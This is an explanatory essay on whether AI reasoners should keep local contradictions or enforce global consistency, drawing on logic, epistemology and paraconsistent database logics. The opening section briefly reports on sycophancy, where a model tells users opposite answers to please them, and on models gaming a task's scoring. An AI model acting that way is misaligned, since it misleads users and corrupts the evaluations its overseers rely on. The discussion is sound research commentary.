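# Should AI reasoners tolerate local contradictions or enforce global consistency?

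## What does it mean for a reasoner to contradict itself?

A reasoner contradicts itself when it holds or says things that cannot all be true. People, databases and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) all do this. A language model answers related questions in many wordings and for many users, and its answers sometimes clash. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to agree with themselves, because many failures become visible only when someone compares answers to different inputs. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Each reply can look sensible alone, but the fault shows when a user with the opposite opinion asks the same question and gets the opposite answer.

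In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models that they had deliberately taught bad habits. The training generally weakened some of these habits, such as exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring, but it strengthened sycophancy. So training a model to be consistent may correct its errors, or it may spread one error to many answers and remove the contradictions that would have exposed it. Even Pres and colleagues do not call for perfect consistency.

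### Consequence and inconsistency

Logicians define these notions by what could be true together. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *The scope of logic* defines a sentence as a consequence of others if there is no case in which the others are all true and it is not. A "case" is roughly a way things might be. The definition does not require any of the sentences to be true. For example, "oranges are musical instruments" is ridiculous, but it follows from "oranges are either fruit or musical instruments" and "oranges are not fruit."

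A set of statements is inconsistent if no case makes them all true, even if any two of them could be true together. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions* gives an example about a wild animal park: there are at least four giraffes, every giraffe is a Martian, and there are no more than two Martians. Any two of these could be true together, but all three could not, so comparing statements only in pairs would miss the inconsistency. Adding a statement never makes an inconsistent set consistent, so at least one has to be removed.

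Global consistency requires that everything a reasoner holds or says, in all contexts, could be true together. A context here means the circumstances of a question, such as its wording, its language, the preceding conversation or the user who asks. A contradiction is local if it affects only part of what the reasoner holds and leaves the rest usable. Some rules of inference allow local contradictions, but the standard rules do not.

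### How one clash proves everything

Take a small industrial plant whose computer stores four statements:

- Valve V is open (*p*). This comes from the plant's register.
- Valve V is closed (*not-p*). This comes from an inspector's note.
- If valve V is open, the tank fills (*if p then q*).
- The alarm has a battery (*r*).

The register and the note contradict each other about the valve. Nobody has reported anything wrong with the alarm. Classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics and of most university courses, nevertheless allows this argument:

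1. The valve is open (*p*).
2. So either the valve is open or the alarm has no battery (*p or not-r*), since an "or" statement needs only one true side.
3. But the valve is not open (*not-p*), which leaves only the other side: the alarm has no battery (*not-r*).

A reasoner that accepts both A and not-A can derive any statement B in two steps. From A it infers "A or B", and from that and not-A it infers B. Neither step looks suspicious. The second is how a detective who knows that the butler or the gardener did it, and that the butler did not, concludes that the gardener did. Logicians call the rule that a contradiction yields every statement explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, and it is now named after C. I. Lewis, who found it independently.

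The definition of consequence gives the same result without a step-by-step derivation. No case makes both *p* and *not-p* true, so no case makes both true while the alarm has a battery. The argument has no counterexample, so it counts as valid. Anyone who wants to block explosion must reject one of the plausible-looking steps or change what counts as a case. Paraconsistent logics do this in various ways.

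The plant's computer can now derive that the alarm has a battery and that it has none. The same three lines would prove that the tank is full of mercury, or any other statement. A theory that contains every statement is called trivial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes triviality, which makes a theory useless, from inconsistency, which is a flaw worth repairing or studying. In classical logic, every inconsistent theory is trivial.

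If a machine both stores information and draws conclusions from it, any contradiction in its data could, under classical rules, support a spurious answer to an unrelated query. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, clerks make mistakes and sources disagree, and no general algorithm finds every logical falsehood. Some contradictions will therefore survive any cleaning of the data.

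A human engineer who read both entries would send someone to check the valve and would not think about the alarm. This does not violate logic. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) argued that logical principles determine what follows from what, not how people should change their beliefs. A person who sees that their premises lead to an absurd conclusion may therefore drop a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. A theorem prover that mechanically answers every query cannot do this unless its designers build in that ability.

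### Stored, inferred, said

A reasoner can contradict itself in what it stores, in what it infers, or in the answers it gives different people. Forbidding contradictions in one of these places does not prevent them in the others, so a designer who wants to forbid them has to decide where.

The plant's computer stores a contradiction outright. Its designers could prevent this by making the database reject the inspector's note until someone withdraws the register entry, but the computer could still infer a contradiction. Suppose the database held only "valve V is open", "if valve V is open, the tank fills" and a gauge reading, "the tank is not filling". No entry negates another, and the contradiction appears only once a program concludes that the tank fills. Harman distinguishes explicit beliefs, which take up room in memory, from implicit ones, which the explicit beliefs obviously imply. A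 check on the explicit entries alone would miss this contradiction.

The program can also keep both entries about the valve and restrict its inferences, for instance by never combining the register with the note in one argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* distinguishes two demands that people easily confuse: believe what follows from your beliefs, and avoid inconsistent beliefs. A reasoner that held *p* and *not-p* and drew every classical consequence would meet the first demand by believing everything. One that held *p* and *if p then q* but formed no view on *q* would be consistent but fail the first demand.

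Consistency in what a system says is separate from consistency in what it stores. If an operator and an inspector both ask about valve V, a system with conflicting records might consistently answer that the records conflict. Or it might tell the operator that the valve is open and the inspector that it is closed, and neither could see the problem without talking to the other. People use assertions as evidence, and a speaker's inconsistent assertions cannot all serve as evidence because at least one is false. Sycophancy does harm by making a model's assertions inconsistent, whatever the model may or may not hold internally.

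Different answers do not always contradict each other. "Valve V is open" on Monday and "valve V is closed" on Tuesday may both be right, and a model may properly explain the valve differently to a child and an engineer. Someone has to judge whether two questions are equivalent before counting a difference between their answers as a fault.

Global consistency rules out contradictions in all of these places. A reasoner that tolerates contradictions can allow them in some places and not others. For example, it can store both records about the valve, keep the conflict from affecting the alarm, and tell anyone who asks that the valve's state is in dispute.

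### Consistency is not truth

Suppose the inspector is right, valve V is closed and the tank is not filling. Then the statements "valve V is open", "the tank is filling" and "the alarm has no battery" are all false, even though they could all be true together. Almost any falsehood is consistent with some set of other statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that even "I am a coffee cup" coheres with some set of propositions.

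An inconsistent set, by contrast, must contain at least one falsehood. A contradiction therefore lets someone checking a reasoner prove that there is an error without knowing the right answer, but it does not show where the error lies. If the plant's staff delete the inspector's note, the store becomes consistent, and the program will conclude that the tank fills. The store then still contains the false register entry, along with a false conclusion drawn from it, and no longer has the contradiction that warned of the error. Deleting the register entry would have been the right repair, but logic alone cannot determine which of the two to delete.

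Consistency can still be some evidence that an answer is correct. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which covers GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong that consistent answers had, but 60% of all errors were consistent answers.

### Does a language model believe anything?

Anyone can list the entries in a database, but it is less clear what a language model holds, and so less clear whether clashing answers are wrong or merely inconvenient. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether coherence norms, which require a thinker's beliefs to fit together, apply to these models at all. They distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of the norms, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms do not apply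 to it.

Answering many questions correctly does not show that a model has beliefs, since people also learn about the world from dictionaries and animal tracks, which have none. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they argue that the states formed in pre-training are not beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, while other representations, such as imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant, can be false without being defective. In pre-training, the first stage of a model's development, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its internal states need only help with that, and a false but simple picture of the world might help more than a true one.

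A second doubt is directly about coherence. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model that captures it faithfully should reproduce them. On this account, humans differ because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even if their evidence about it conflicts.

Both doubts weaken once developers train a model further for truthfulness, for example by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be truthful. Being true then becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states, and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only pre-training are generally arational, while models tuned for truthfulness can have beliefs and are subject to coherence norms. They accept that other things could have the same effect, such as a camera that ties the model's states to what is in front of it, or training text selected for being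 true.

The argument is weakest where it links reward to truth, because human raters reward what they believe, as Hofweber and colleagues concede. Pres and colleagues trace sycophancy to this kind of training on human preferences. Such training may leave a model aiming partly at truth and partly at approval.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure a model's credence, or how strongly it believes something. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities it assigns to all forms of "yes", and divide by the total for all forms of "yes" and "no". If the model is asked whether valve V is open and gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and the remainder to evasions, its credence that the valve is open is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the same procedure gives 0.5 for "valve V is not open", the two credences add up to 1.25, but probability theory requires them to add up to 1.

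An argument by the philosopher James Joyce shows why a truth-seeker should avoid contradictory credences. It measures the error of credences by their squared distance from the facts, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. For any credences that break the rules of probability, some others that obey them have a smaller error whatever the facts are. Here, credences of 0.625 that the valve is open and 0.375 that it is closed would reduce the error from about 0.31 to 0.28 if it is open, and from about 0.81 to 0.78 if it is closed. The measure relies on a model's answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

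Even where the norms apply, a contradiction is hard to interpret. A model with both kinds of training is subject to two standards, truth and fidelity to incoherent text, and an inconsistent answer may fail one and meet the other. Hofweber and colleagues think that only models trained from scratch on text of known coherence could separate the two standards.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a more practical approach and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Then they tested whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers and read as a degree of belief, predicted the others.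 This number ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This is a narrow sense of belief, because the unknown fact in each case always had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a given player is the werewolf. It also need not resemble human belief, just as saying that a dog believes something does not imply that it thinks like a person. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also makes this comparison with animals.

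On this approach, a model can hold a fairly stable belief and still give answers that seem to clash, such as calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a bet that those odds favor. Smolin and Wilder found much less of this in the most capable models. They also found that a model's degree of belief shifts as it reasons through a problem, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to a single running conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Two conversations that disagree about valve V might then be more like two witnesses than one person contradicting herself. Either way, the plant's operator has to decide whether to open the outlet, and one of the two answers she has is false.

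## Can it be reasonable to keep beliefs that cannot all be true?

The plant's operator knows that one of her two answers about valve V is false, and she knows where to look for the mistake. Most reasoners know less about their mistakes. They can have good grounds for each of a thousand beliefs, and also for thinking that some of them are false, without knowing which ones.

### The author who expects mistakes

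*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) presents this predicament as a puzzle. An author believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and says in the preface, that this one contains some too. Each of these beliefs seems sensible, but they cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

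Suppose the book makes 100 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and that mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that all 100 claims are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The author should therefore expect at least one mistake, with a probability of about 63%, even though each claim seems worth believing. With 459 such claims, the chance of a mistake passes 99%, and the preface's statement that the book contains a mistake is then as well supported as any claim in the book.

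The independence of the claims matters here. If all 100 came from one source and were either all true or all false, the whole book would be 99% likely to be right, and the author would have no reason to write such a preface.

Global consistency would require the author to give something up, and every option looks bad. If the author drops the preface's admission of error, the author is in effect claiming that the book is perfect. If the author keeps the admission and drops a single claim, the remaining beliefs imply that the dropped claim is false, although it was 99% likely to be true. Suspending judgment on all 100 claims would avoid about one falehood but lose about 99 truths. Makinson's tentative answer was that each belief is rational but the collection is not, so the author must change something, though Makinson did not say what.

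Some philosophers explain how the author can be reasonable by tying belief to probability. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, study the view that it is rational to believe a statement once its probability reaches some threshold. The threshold must be above one half, so a reasoner who follows this rule never believes both a statement and its negation, although larger sets of beliefs can still be inconsistent.

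Suppose a plant has four pumps, exactly one has failed, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. "Pump 1 works" has probability 0.75, and so do the matching statements about pumps 2, 3 and 4. An engineer who believes any statement with a probability of at least 0.75 would believe all four, even though they cannot all be true. If she acted on all of them, she would not inspect any pump.

Suppose a reasoner holds a belief only if its probability is at least *t*. The chance that at least one of *n* such beliefs is false is then no more than *n*(1 − *t*). If that figure is below 1, the beliefs could all be true together. An inconsistent set therefore needs at least 1/(1 − *t*) members, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.75 and 100 at a threshold of 0.99. Raising the threshold makes the smallest possible inconsistent set larger, but does not rule out inconsistency.

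Flaminio and colleagues worked out when beliefs based on a probability threshold include all their logical consequences. With *n* equally likely possibilities, the threshold must exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the reasoner believes only what is certain. When some possibilities are likelier than others, a lower threshold can work if each possibility the beliefs leave open is more likely than all the excluded ones combined. An engineer who is 90% sure that pump 1 is the broken one can set her threshold at 0.9, believe that pump 1 has failed, and believe everything that follows from it.

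In the other cases, the threshold view keeps the contradiction local by giving up a rule of inference. A reasoner who believes A and also B may no longer conclude "A and B", because the combined statement can be less probable than either part. Inference from a single belief remains safe, since whatever follows from a statement is at least as probable as the statement.

### Probabilities instead of beliefs

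Bayesians, who represent a reasoner's opinions as probabilities, can reply that the author's problem comes from rounding 0.99 up to "true". The author should instead assign a probability of 0.99 to each claim, 0.37 to all of them being true, and 0.63 to the book containing a mistake. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so a reasoner could meet a global standard of coherence and still expect to be wrong about something.

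The reply works for the preface, but it is very hard for a reasoner with finite computing power to put into practice. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the truths of arithmetic, and so from 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever it follows from. A perfectly coherent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

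Simpler cases can also take a lot of computation. The obvious way to check whether a set of linked yes-or-no statements can all be true is to try every combination of true and false for their basic parts. With 100 basic parts there are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need around 40,000 years. Cleverer programs settle many practical cases quickly, but no known method is quick in every case.

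Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that have not yet worked out everything their beliefs imply. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 0.6 will buy or sell the share for 60 cents. A reasoner with incoherent prices can lose money whichever statements are true. If it prices "valve V is open" at 75 cents and "valve V is not open" at 50 cents, a trader can sell the reasoner both shares for $1.25 and later pay out only $1, so the reasoner loses 25 cents.

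The traditional argument for coherence rules out every sure loss of this kind. Logical induction requires only that no trading strategy computable in reasonable time (polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from a limited risk. If spotting a contradiction takes an astronomically long calculation, no such strategy can exploit it, so the contradiction doesn't violate the standard.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that satisfies this requirement and proved that it has many attractive properties. It learns to assign about 10% probability to "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" when *n* is large, provided no quick method predicts the digits. It often learns that statements follow a pattern long before it could prove them individually. However, its probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit of infinite computing time.

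*Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that coherence in the limit does not by itself constrain any finite stage. A reasoner could be certain both that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 until it ran the program, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical induction improves on this by learning many such relations between claims early, but the guarantees about how early are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". So even their theory of good reasoning does not require a reasoner to be consistent at any given moment.

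### The early case in AI

AI researchers were already arguing about consistency in the 1970s. Many of their programs stored facts as logical statements and tried to work out what to do next by proof. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that this approach would keep failing on realistic problems, and wrote, "I do not believe that consistency is necessary or even desirable".

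Minsky gives the example of the word "near". If A is near B and B is near C, it seems to follow that A is near C, but applying that rule often enough makes everything near everything else. People use it for a step or two and then stop. In the logical systems Minsky criticized, a programmer could not add an instruction to stop, because new axioms could only add conclusions. Minsky also describes a mathematician who, when warned that one more logical step would lead to a paradox, answered in all seriousness that he would not take that step.

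Minsky thought that what mattered for an intelligent system was how it handled conflicts and learned from its mistakes. The examples show that a reasoner should sometimes decline to draw a valid inference, but they don't show that it should store contradictions.

In 1986 Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, gave the case a proof. Perlis was studying default reasoning, in which a program draws the usual conclusion unless it has information to the contrary. Told that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies, and it withdraws the conclusion if it learns that Tweety is an ostrich. A program like this that looks after a zoo might reason as follows:

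1. It considers 1,000 birds one at a time and concludes of each that it can fly.
2. It keeps a list of these conclusions.
3. It knows that default reasoning sometimes fails, so it believes that at least one conclusion still on the list is false.

The program now believes 1,000 statements and also believes that at least one of them is false. Perlis proved that any reasoner is inconsistent if it can recall its default conclusions and believes that some of those it still holds are wrong. No contradiction would follow if the program believed only that it had a false belief and could not list the beliefs in question.

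A human zookeeper could manage quite well with inconsistent beliefs like these. She keeps every cage shut because she believes of each bird that it can fly, and she worries when the vet is late because she believes that some of the birds are too ill to fly. Both habits are sensible. She avoids trouble by never combining the 1,000 beliefs into the single statement that all the birds can fly, which the threshold view also rules out.

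A Bayesian would have the program store "bird 17 probably flies" instead. Perlis anticipated an objection of this sort and answered that a reasoner believes a statement, by definition, if it is willing to use that statement as a step in making plans. Someone may say that their car is only probably where they parked it, but if they make no plans for finding it gone, they believe in this sense that it is there. Adding "probably" to its beliefs does not make a reasoner consistent if it ignores that uncertainty when planning. The theorem would not apply to a reasoner that carried its uncertainty through every plan, but that reasoner would again face the difficulty of staying coherent.

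### Limited time and memory

Harman, who separated logic from belief change, argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs may do best to keep it and avoid inferences that exploit it. Sometimes they cannot repair it without great difficulty, or do not have time to work out how. He also thought that people should not clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. On his view, there are therefore exceptions to both of logic's apparent demands, to believe what follows and to avoid contradictions.

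In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) based a similar argument on psychology. Short-term memory holds about six meaningful items at a time. A person's other beliefs sit in long-term memory, which works roughly like a filing system. People can compare two beliefs only when they bring both to mind, so they will miss many contradictions between beliefs in different files. Cherniak concluded that rationality requires people to remove some, but not all, of the inconsistencies in their beliefs.

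This also explains why the preface seems less absurd when the book is long. Someone who makes such an admission about a single belief, saying "*p*, but my belief that *p* is false", is plainly confused. But a person's whole stock of beliefs is too large to list and very probably inconsistent already, so admitting to a mistake somewhere in it does little further harm.

Cherniak's examples also show that people can miss important connections between beliefs kept in separate files. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds left clear spots in cultures of bacteria and that a clear spot meant no bacteria were growing there. They seem to have treated the spots as a laboratory nuisance and the growth of bacteria as a matter of theory, and they did not consider that molds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak's other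 example is a man who lights a match to see whether a gasoline tank is empty. He knows that flames ignite gasoline, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light.

Harman and Cherniak excuse inconsistency because maintaining consistency takes time and memory. This excuse is weaker for a machine, which has more of both than a person does, but the 40,000-year calculation suggests that it will always apply to some degree.

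### Lewis's streets

Another argument, which does not depend on scarcity, starts from an example that the philosopher Lewis published in 1982 in *Logic for Equivocators*. Lewis had once believed three things about Princeton, New Jersey: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the railroad were roughly parallel. By "roughly" Lewis meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

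Lewis did not come to believe everything as a result, or even the three statements joined together. He explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent, that came into use in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about Nassau Street's direction, another contained the belief about the railroad's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel.

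A reasoner of this kind can use full classical logic inside each compartment, as long as it never combines premises from two of them. This blocks the derivation about the plant's alarm if the register entry and the inspector's note are in different compartments. Lewis noted that the restriction also blocks harmless inferences, such as conjoining two beliefs from different compartments.

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. If someone asked the way north, Lewis would point across the street when on Nassau Street, but along the tracks when on the train. Egan argues that a single store of beliefs cannot explain this, even one that allows contradictions. People in Lewis's position act on one sensible map in one place and a different one in another, rather than walking around Princeton as if its geography were impossible.

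When Lewis compared the two maps, both turned out to be wrong, since the street and the railroad run northeast–southwest. Keeping them separate had allowed both errors to persist.

Egan nevertheless argued in 2008 that compartments can be better than a unified mind, and the later chapter restates the argument. Suppose a reasoner cannot switch off an unreliable way of forming beliefs. In a unified mind, each bad belief can serve as a premise for any inference and guide any action. A compartment limits both kinds of damage. The unified reasoner may end up holding only the badly supported belief, while the divided one also keeps the belief that its evidence supports. More processing power would not remove this advantage, and could even make the unified mind worse off by letting it draw more conclusions from the bad belief.

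Egan adds the case of a philosophy student who becomes convinced that nothing causes anything. The student may do well to argue from that belief in the seminar and to ignore it when playing billiards afterwards.

The argument depends on the reasoner being stuck with its unreliable source. A Bayesian would say that a reasoner with unlimited processing power should work out how often the source is wrong and discount its information accordingly, which would make the compartment unnecessary. That is right if the reasoner can tell which beliefs came from the source and how reliable the source is, so Egan's case is strongest when the reasoner can't tell these things. Egan also accepts that a well-supported belief should usually be available for more purposes rather than fewer.

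### Do compartments explain anything?

Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that talk of compartments only redescribes the behavior it is meant to explain. Suppose someone says that Lewis pointed along the tracks because the railroad compartment was active. They can explain "active" only by saying that the compartment's beliefs were guiding what Lewis did, so their explanation amounts to saying that Lewis acted on those beliefs when he was acting on them.

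Norby doubts that psychology could supply real compartments. What people recall depends heavily on cues. For example, someone who cannot name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". Different cues can call up different memories from the same memory system, so the boundaries that would explain cases like Lewis's do not match the divisions psychologists have found.

Acting on a claim in some circumstances is also not enough to show that someone believes it, since people do the same when they go along with a false remark to keep a conversation moving. If someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, a listener may talk as if the tooth were gold while knowing that it is not.

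Egan recognizes the danger that a theorist could explain any behavior by inventing a new compartment for each action, so the theory needs a limit on how finely it divides a mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, propose that compartments are separate stores, and that the mind keeps each one consistent without checking it against the others. They cite conditioning experiments. A dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings. In another room, the bell rings repeatedly without food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. The effect can survive as many as 160 trials of unlearning. On their account, the unlearning changed only one of the stores.

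This gives the theory some content, because it predicts that a correction made in one setting may fail in another. The prediction does not fully answer Norby, who could say that the first room is just a cue. The experiments show that context matters to what an animal or person has learned, but they do not settle whether the mind has compartments with definite boundaries.

An engineer can avoid the dispute by drawing the boundaries in advance. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in logical form. Its builders divided the knowledge into "microtheories", each with its own subject or assumptions. Each microtheory must be internally consistent, but one may contradict another. For example, a microtheory about the real world can include the claim that there are no vampires, while one about fiction includes the claim that Dracula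 is a vampire. A specialized microtheory can inherit facts from more general ones, so the builders don't have to re-enter basic facts about time and space for every subject. The compartments explain Cyc's answers, because anyone can look up which microtheory the program used. Nobody draws such boundaries in a language model, so it takes experiments to find out whether a trained model has compartments.

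### What compartments cost

Whether compartments are worth having depends on how much true information they keep from spreading. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 from each of five compartments. A new input, whether true or false, affects only the 20 answers from its compartment, whereas in a unified store it would affect all 100.

Suppose 95 of every 100 inputs are true. In the unified store, true inputs improve answers 9,500 times and false ones damage them 500 times. With compartments, the figures are 1,900 and 100. Compartments therefore prevent 400 cases of damage but lose 7,600 improvements. The unified store is better unless a case of damage does more than 7,600/400 = 19 times as much harm as an improvement does good.

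That figure is the ratio of true inputs to false ones, so it doesn't depend on the number of compartments. If 99% of inputs were true it would be 99, and if 60% were true it would be 1.5. A system with reliable inputs needs a strong reason to divide them into compartments.

The calculation also implies that compartments are never the best choice if every input is equally reliable. When the harm from damage is more than 19 times the gain from an improvement, the average input does more harm than good even inside a compartment, and the system would do better to refuse it. Compartments look better when some sources are less reliable than others.

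Suppose the plant's computer receives 1,000 inputs. Of these, 900 are gauge readings, 99% of them true, and 100 are secondhand reports, 59% of them true. Overall, 95% of the inputs are still true. Suppose also that an improved answer adds 1 point to the score and a damaged one subtracts 10.

| Policy | Total points |
|---|---|
| Share everything | 45,000 |
| Keep every input in one compartment | 9,000 |
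| Share the readings, keep each report in one compartment | 73,080 |
| Share the readings, refuse the reports | 80,100 |

Dividing everything up is the worst policy, as the earlier sum suggests. Confining only the reports is much better than sharing them, but refusing them is better still. Egan's argument applies when the reasoner cannot refuse them because it cannot help forming the beliefs. Confinement can also be better than refusal if the reports are useful on their own subject and harmful elsewhere, as beliefs about Dracula are.

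The calculation treats 100 wrong answers as exactly five times as bad as 20. A plant might survive 20 bad decisions but not 100, in which case compartments would be worthwhile even when the damage is far less than 19 times the gain from an improvement. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of disagreements between compartments that might help someone find an error.

Compartments help little with valve V itself, because the register entry and the inspector's note are about the same valve, and an operator needs to see both to decide whether to trust either. If both records are in one compartment and the system applies classical logic there, it can still prove that the alarm has no battery.

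## How can a logic reason from contradictory premises without proving everything?

A paraconsistent logic lets the plant's computer keep the register entry and the inspector's note in one store and reason from both without explosion.

Paraconsistency is a property of a logic's rules of inference, so someone who adopts such a logic need not think that valve V is both open and closed. Some philosophers, called dialetheists, do believe that certain contradictions are true. One of their candidates is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and untrue if it is. Dialetheists generally need a paraconsistent logic to avoid accepting every statement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most paraconsistent logics do not depend on their view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the more modest users of these logics, who regard every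 contradiction as a fault and want to limit the damage, to doctors or mechanics.

The proof about the alarm ends with disjunctive syllogism, which rules out one half of an "or" statement to infer the other. Some paraconsistent logics reject this step, and others keep it but restrict which premises a single argument may combine.

### A third truth value

In 1979 the philosopher Graham Priest published a logic called LP, for "logic of paradox", in which a statement can be true, false or both. Priest is a dialetheist, but a database designer can read "both" as "the records support this and also deny it". The values of longer statements depend on their parts:

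| A | B | not-A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both | both |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | both | true | false | both | true |
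| false | false | true | false | false | true |

The last column gives the material conditional, in which "if A then B" means only "not-A or B". An argument is valid in LP if the conclusion is true or both whenever every premise is true or both. A single assignment of values that makes every premise true or both and the conclusion false only is enough to show that an argument is invalid.

In the plant example, let "the valve is open" (*p*) be both true and false, "the tank fills" (*q*) be false, and "the alarm has a battery" (*r*) be true. Then *not-p* and *if p then q* are also both true and false. All four stored statements are acceptable, but "the alarm has no battery" is false, so it does not follow from them. The old proof fails at its last step. "The valve is open or the alarm has no battery" is acceptable only because its first half is both true and false, and the inspector's note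 does not rule out that half, since the register still supports it.

The same assignment shows that LP loses modus ponens, probably the most familiar rule in logic. Both *p* and *if p then q* are acceptable, but *q* is false, so LP does not allow the computer to conclude that the tank fills. The rule fails because the material conditional means only "the valve is not open, or the tank fills", which the inspector's note alone makes acceptable, whether or not the tank fills.

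The loss also affects parts of the store that contain no contradiction. Suppose the store contains the undisputed records "valve W is open" and "if valve W is open, tank 2 fills." In LP, it still does not follow that tank 2 fills, because a valid argument must hold under every assignment of truth values, including those that make "valve W is open" both true and false.

Logicians can fix this by adding a conditional that is not defined in terms of "not" and "or". Relevant logics, which require a connection between premises and conclusion, have a conditional that obeys modus ponens even when the premises conflict. But if the plant's rule uses this conditional, the computer will conclude from the disputed register entry alone that the tank fills. A designer who wants rules to work normally therefore has to accept that the computer will also draw conclusions from bad records.

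### Four values for a database

In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for computers that answer questions from stored information. Each value records what the computer's sources have reported about a statement: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. The value "both" is quite ordinary, since it describes the reports and doesn't imply that the statement is actually both true and false.

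The computer keeps track of support for a statement and support against it separately. "A and B" has support if both parts do, and has support against it if either part does. "A or B" has support if either part does, and has support against it only if both parts do. Negation swaps the two kinds of support, so it turns true into false and leaves "both" and "neither" as they are. These rules give the following tables:

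| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
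| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

In the plant example, *p* is both true and false, and *r* is true. If nobody has reported on the tank, *q* is neither true nor false. The contradiction again does not refute the battery claim, because *not-r* is false, and *q* again does not follow from *p* and the material conditional.

Some of the truth-table entries are surprising because they can hide a conflict that a statement rests on. Combining "both" and "neither" with "or" gives plain "true". So "the valve is open or the tank is full of mercury" comes out as undisputed, although its only support is the disputed register entry.

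*Queries With Exact Truth Values on Concept and Role Atoms* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2026) applies Belnap's values to databases with general rules. In its example, a university's records list Ann as both an associate professor and the head of a chair. Under the rules, heads of chairs are full professors and no full professor is an associate professor. In classical logic, the database implies that Ann is a university course. In the four-valued logic, it implies that she is and is not an associate professor, but not that she is a course.

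Their query language lets users ask for everyone who is "exactly" an associate professor, meaning that the records support this and nothing counts against it. This query leaves Ann out. Earlier query languages for such databases had no way to ask this, so there was little point in recording that a statement was disputed. Bienvenu and colleagues show that, with simple rules, those languages gave the same answers as a system that ignored all the negative rules.

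Their rules use a conditional that obeys modus ponens. If the plant's computer worked this way, "the tank fills" would follow from the register entry and would count as exactly true, because no record contradicts it. An operator who asked about the tank could get that answer without learning that it depends on a disputed valve.

Some inferences still fail even when the data are consistent. If a database records that a spare part is in store A or store B, and that it is not in store B, we can conclude in classical logic that it is in store A. We cannot conclude this in the four-valued logic, which allows "the part is in store B" to be both true and false. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that consistent databases with Horn rules avoid this problem, at least for queries about what is true or exactly true. A Horn rule, such as "if the valve is open, the tank fills", leads to a definite conclusion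 instead of a choice between alternatives.

### Reasoning from consistent subsets

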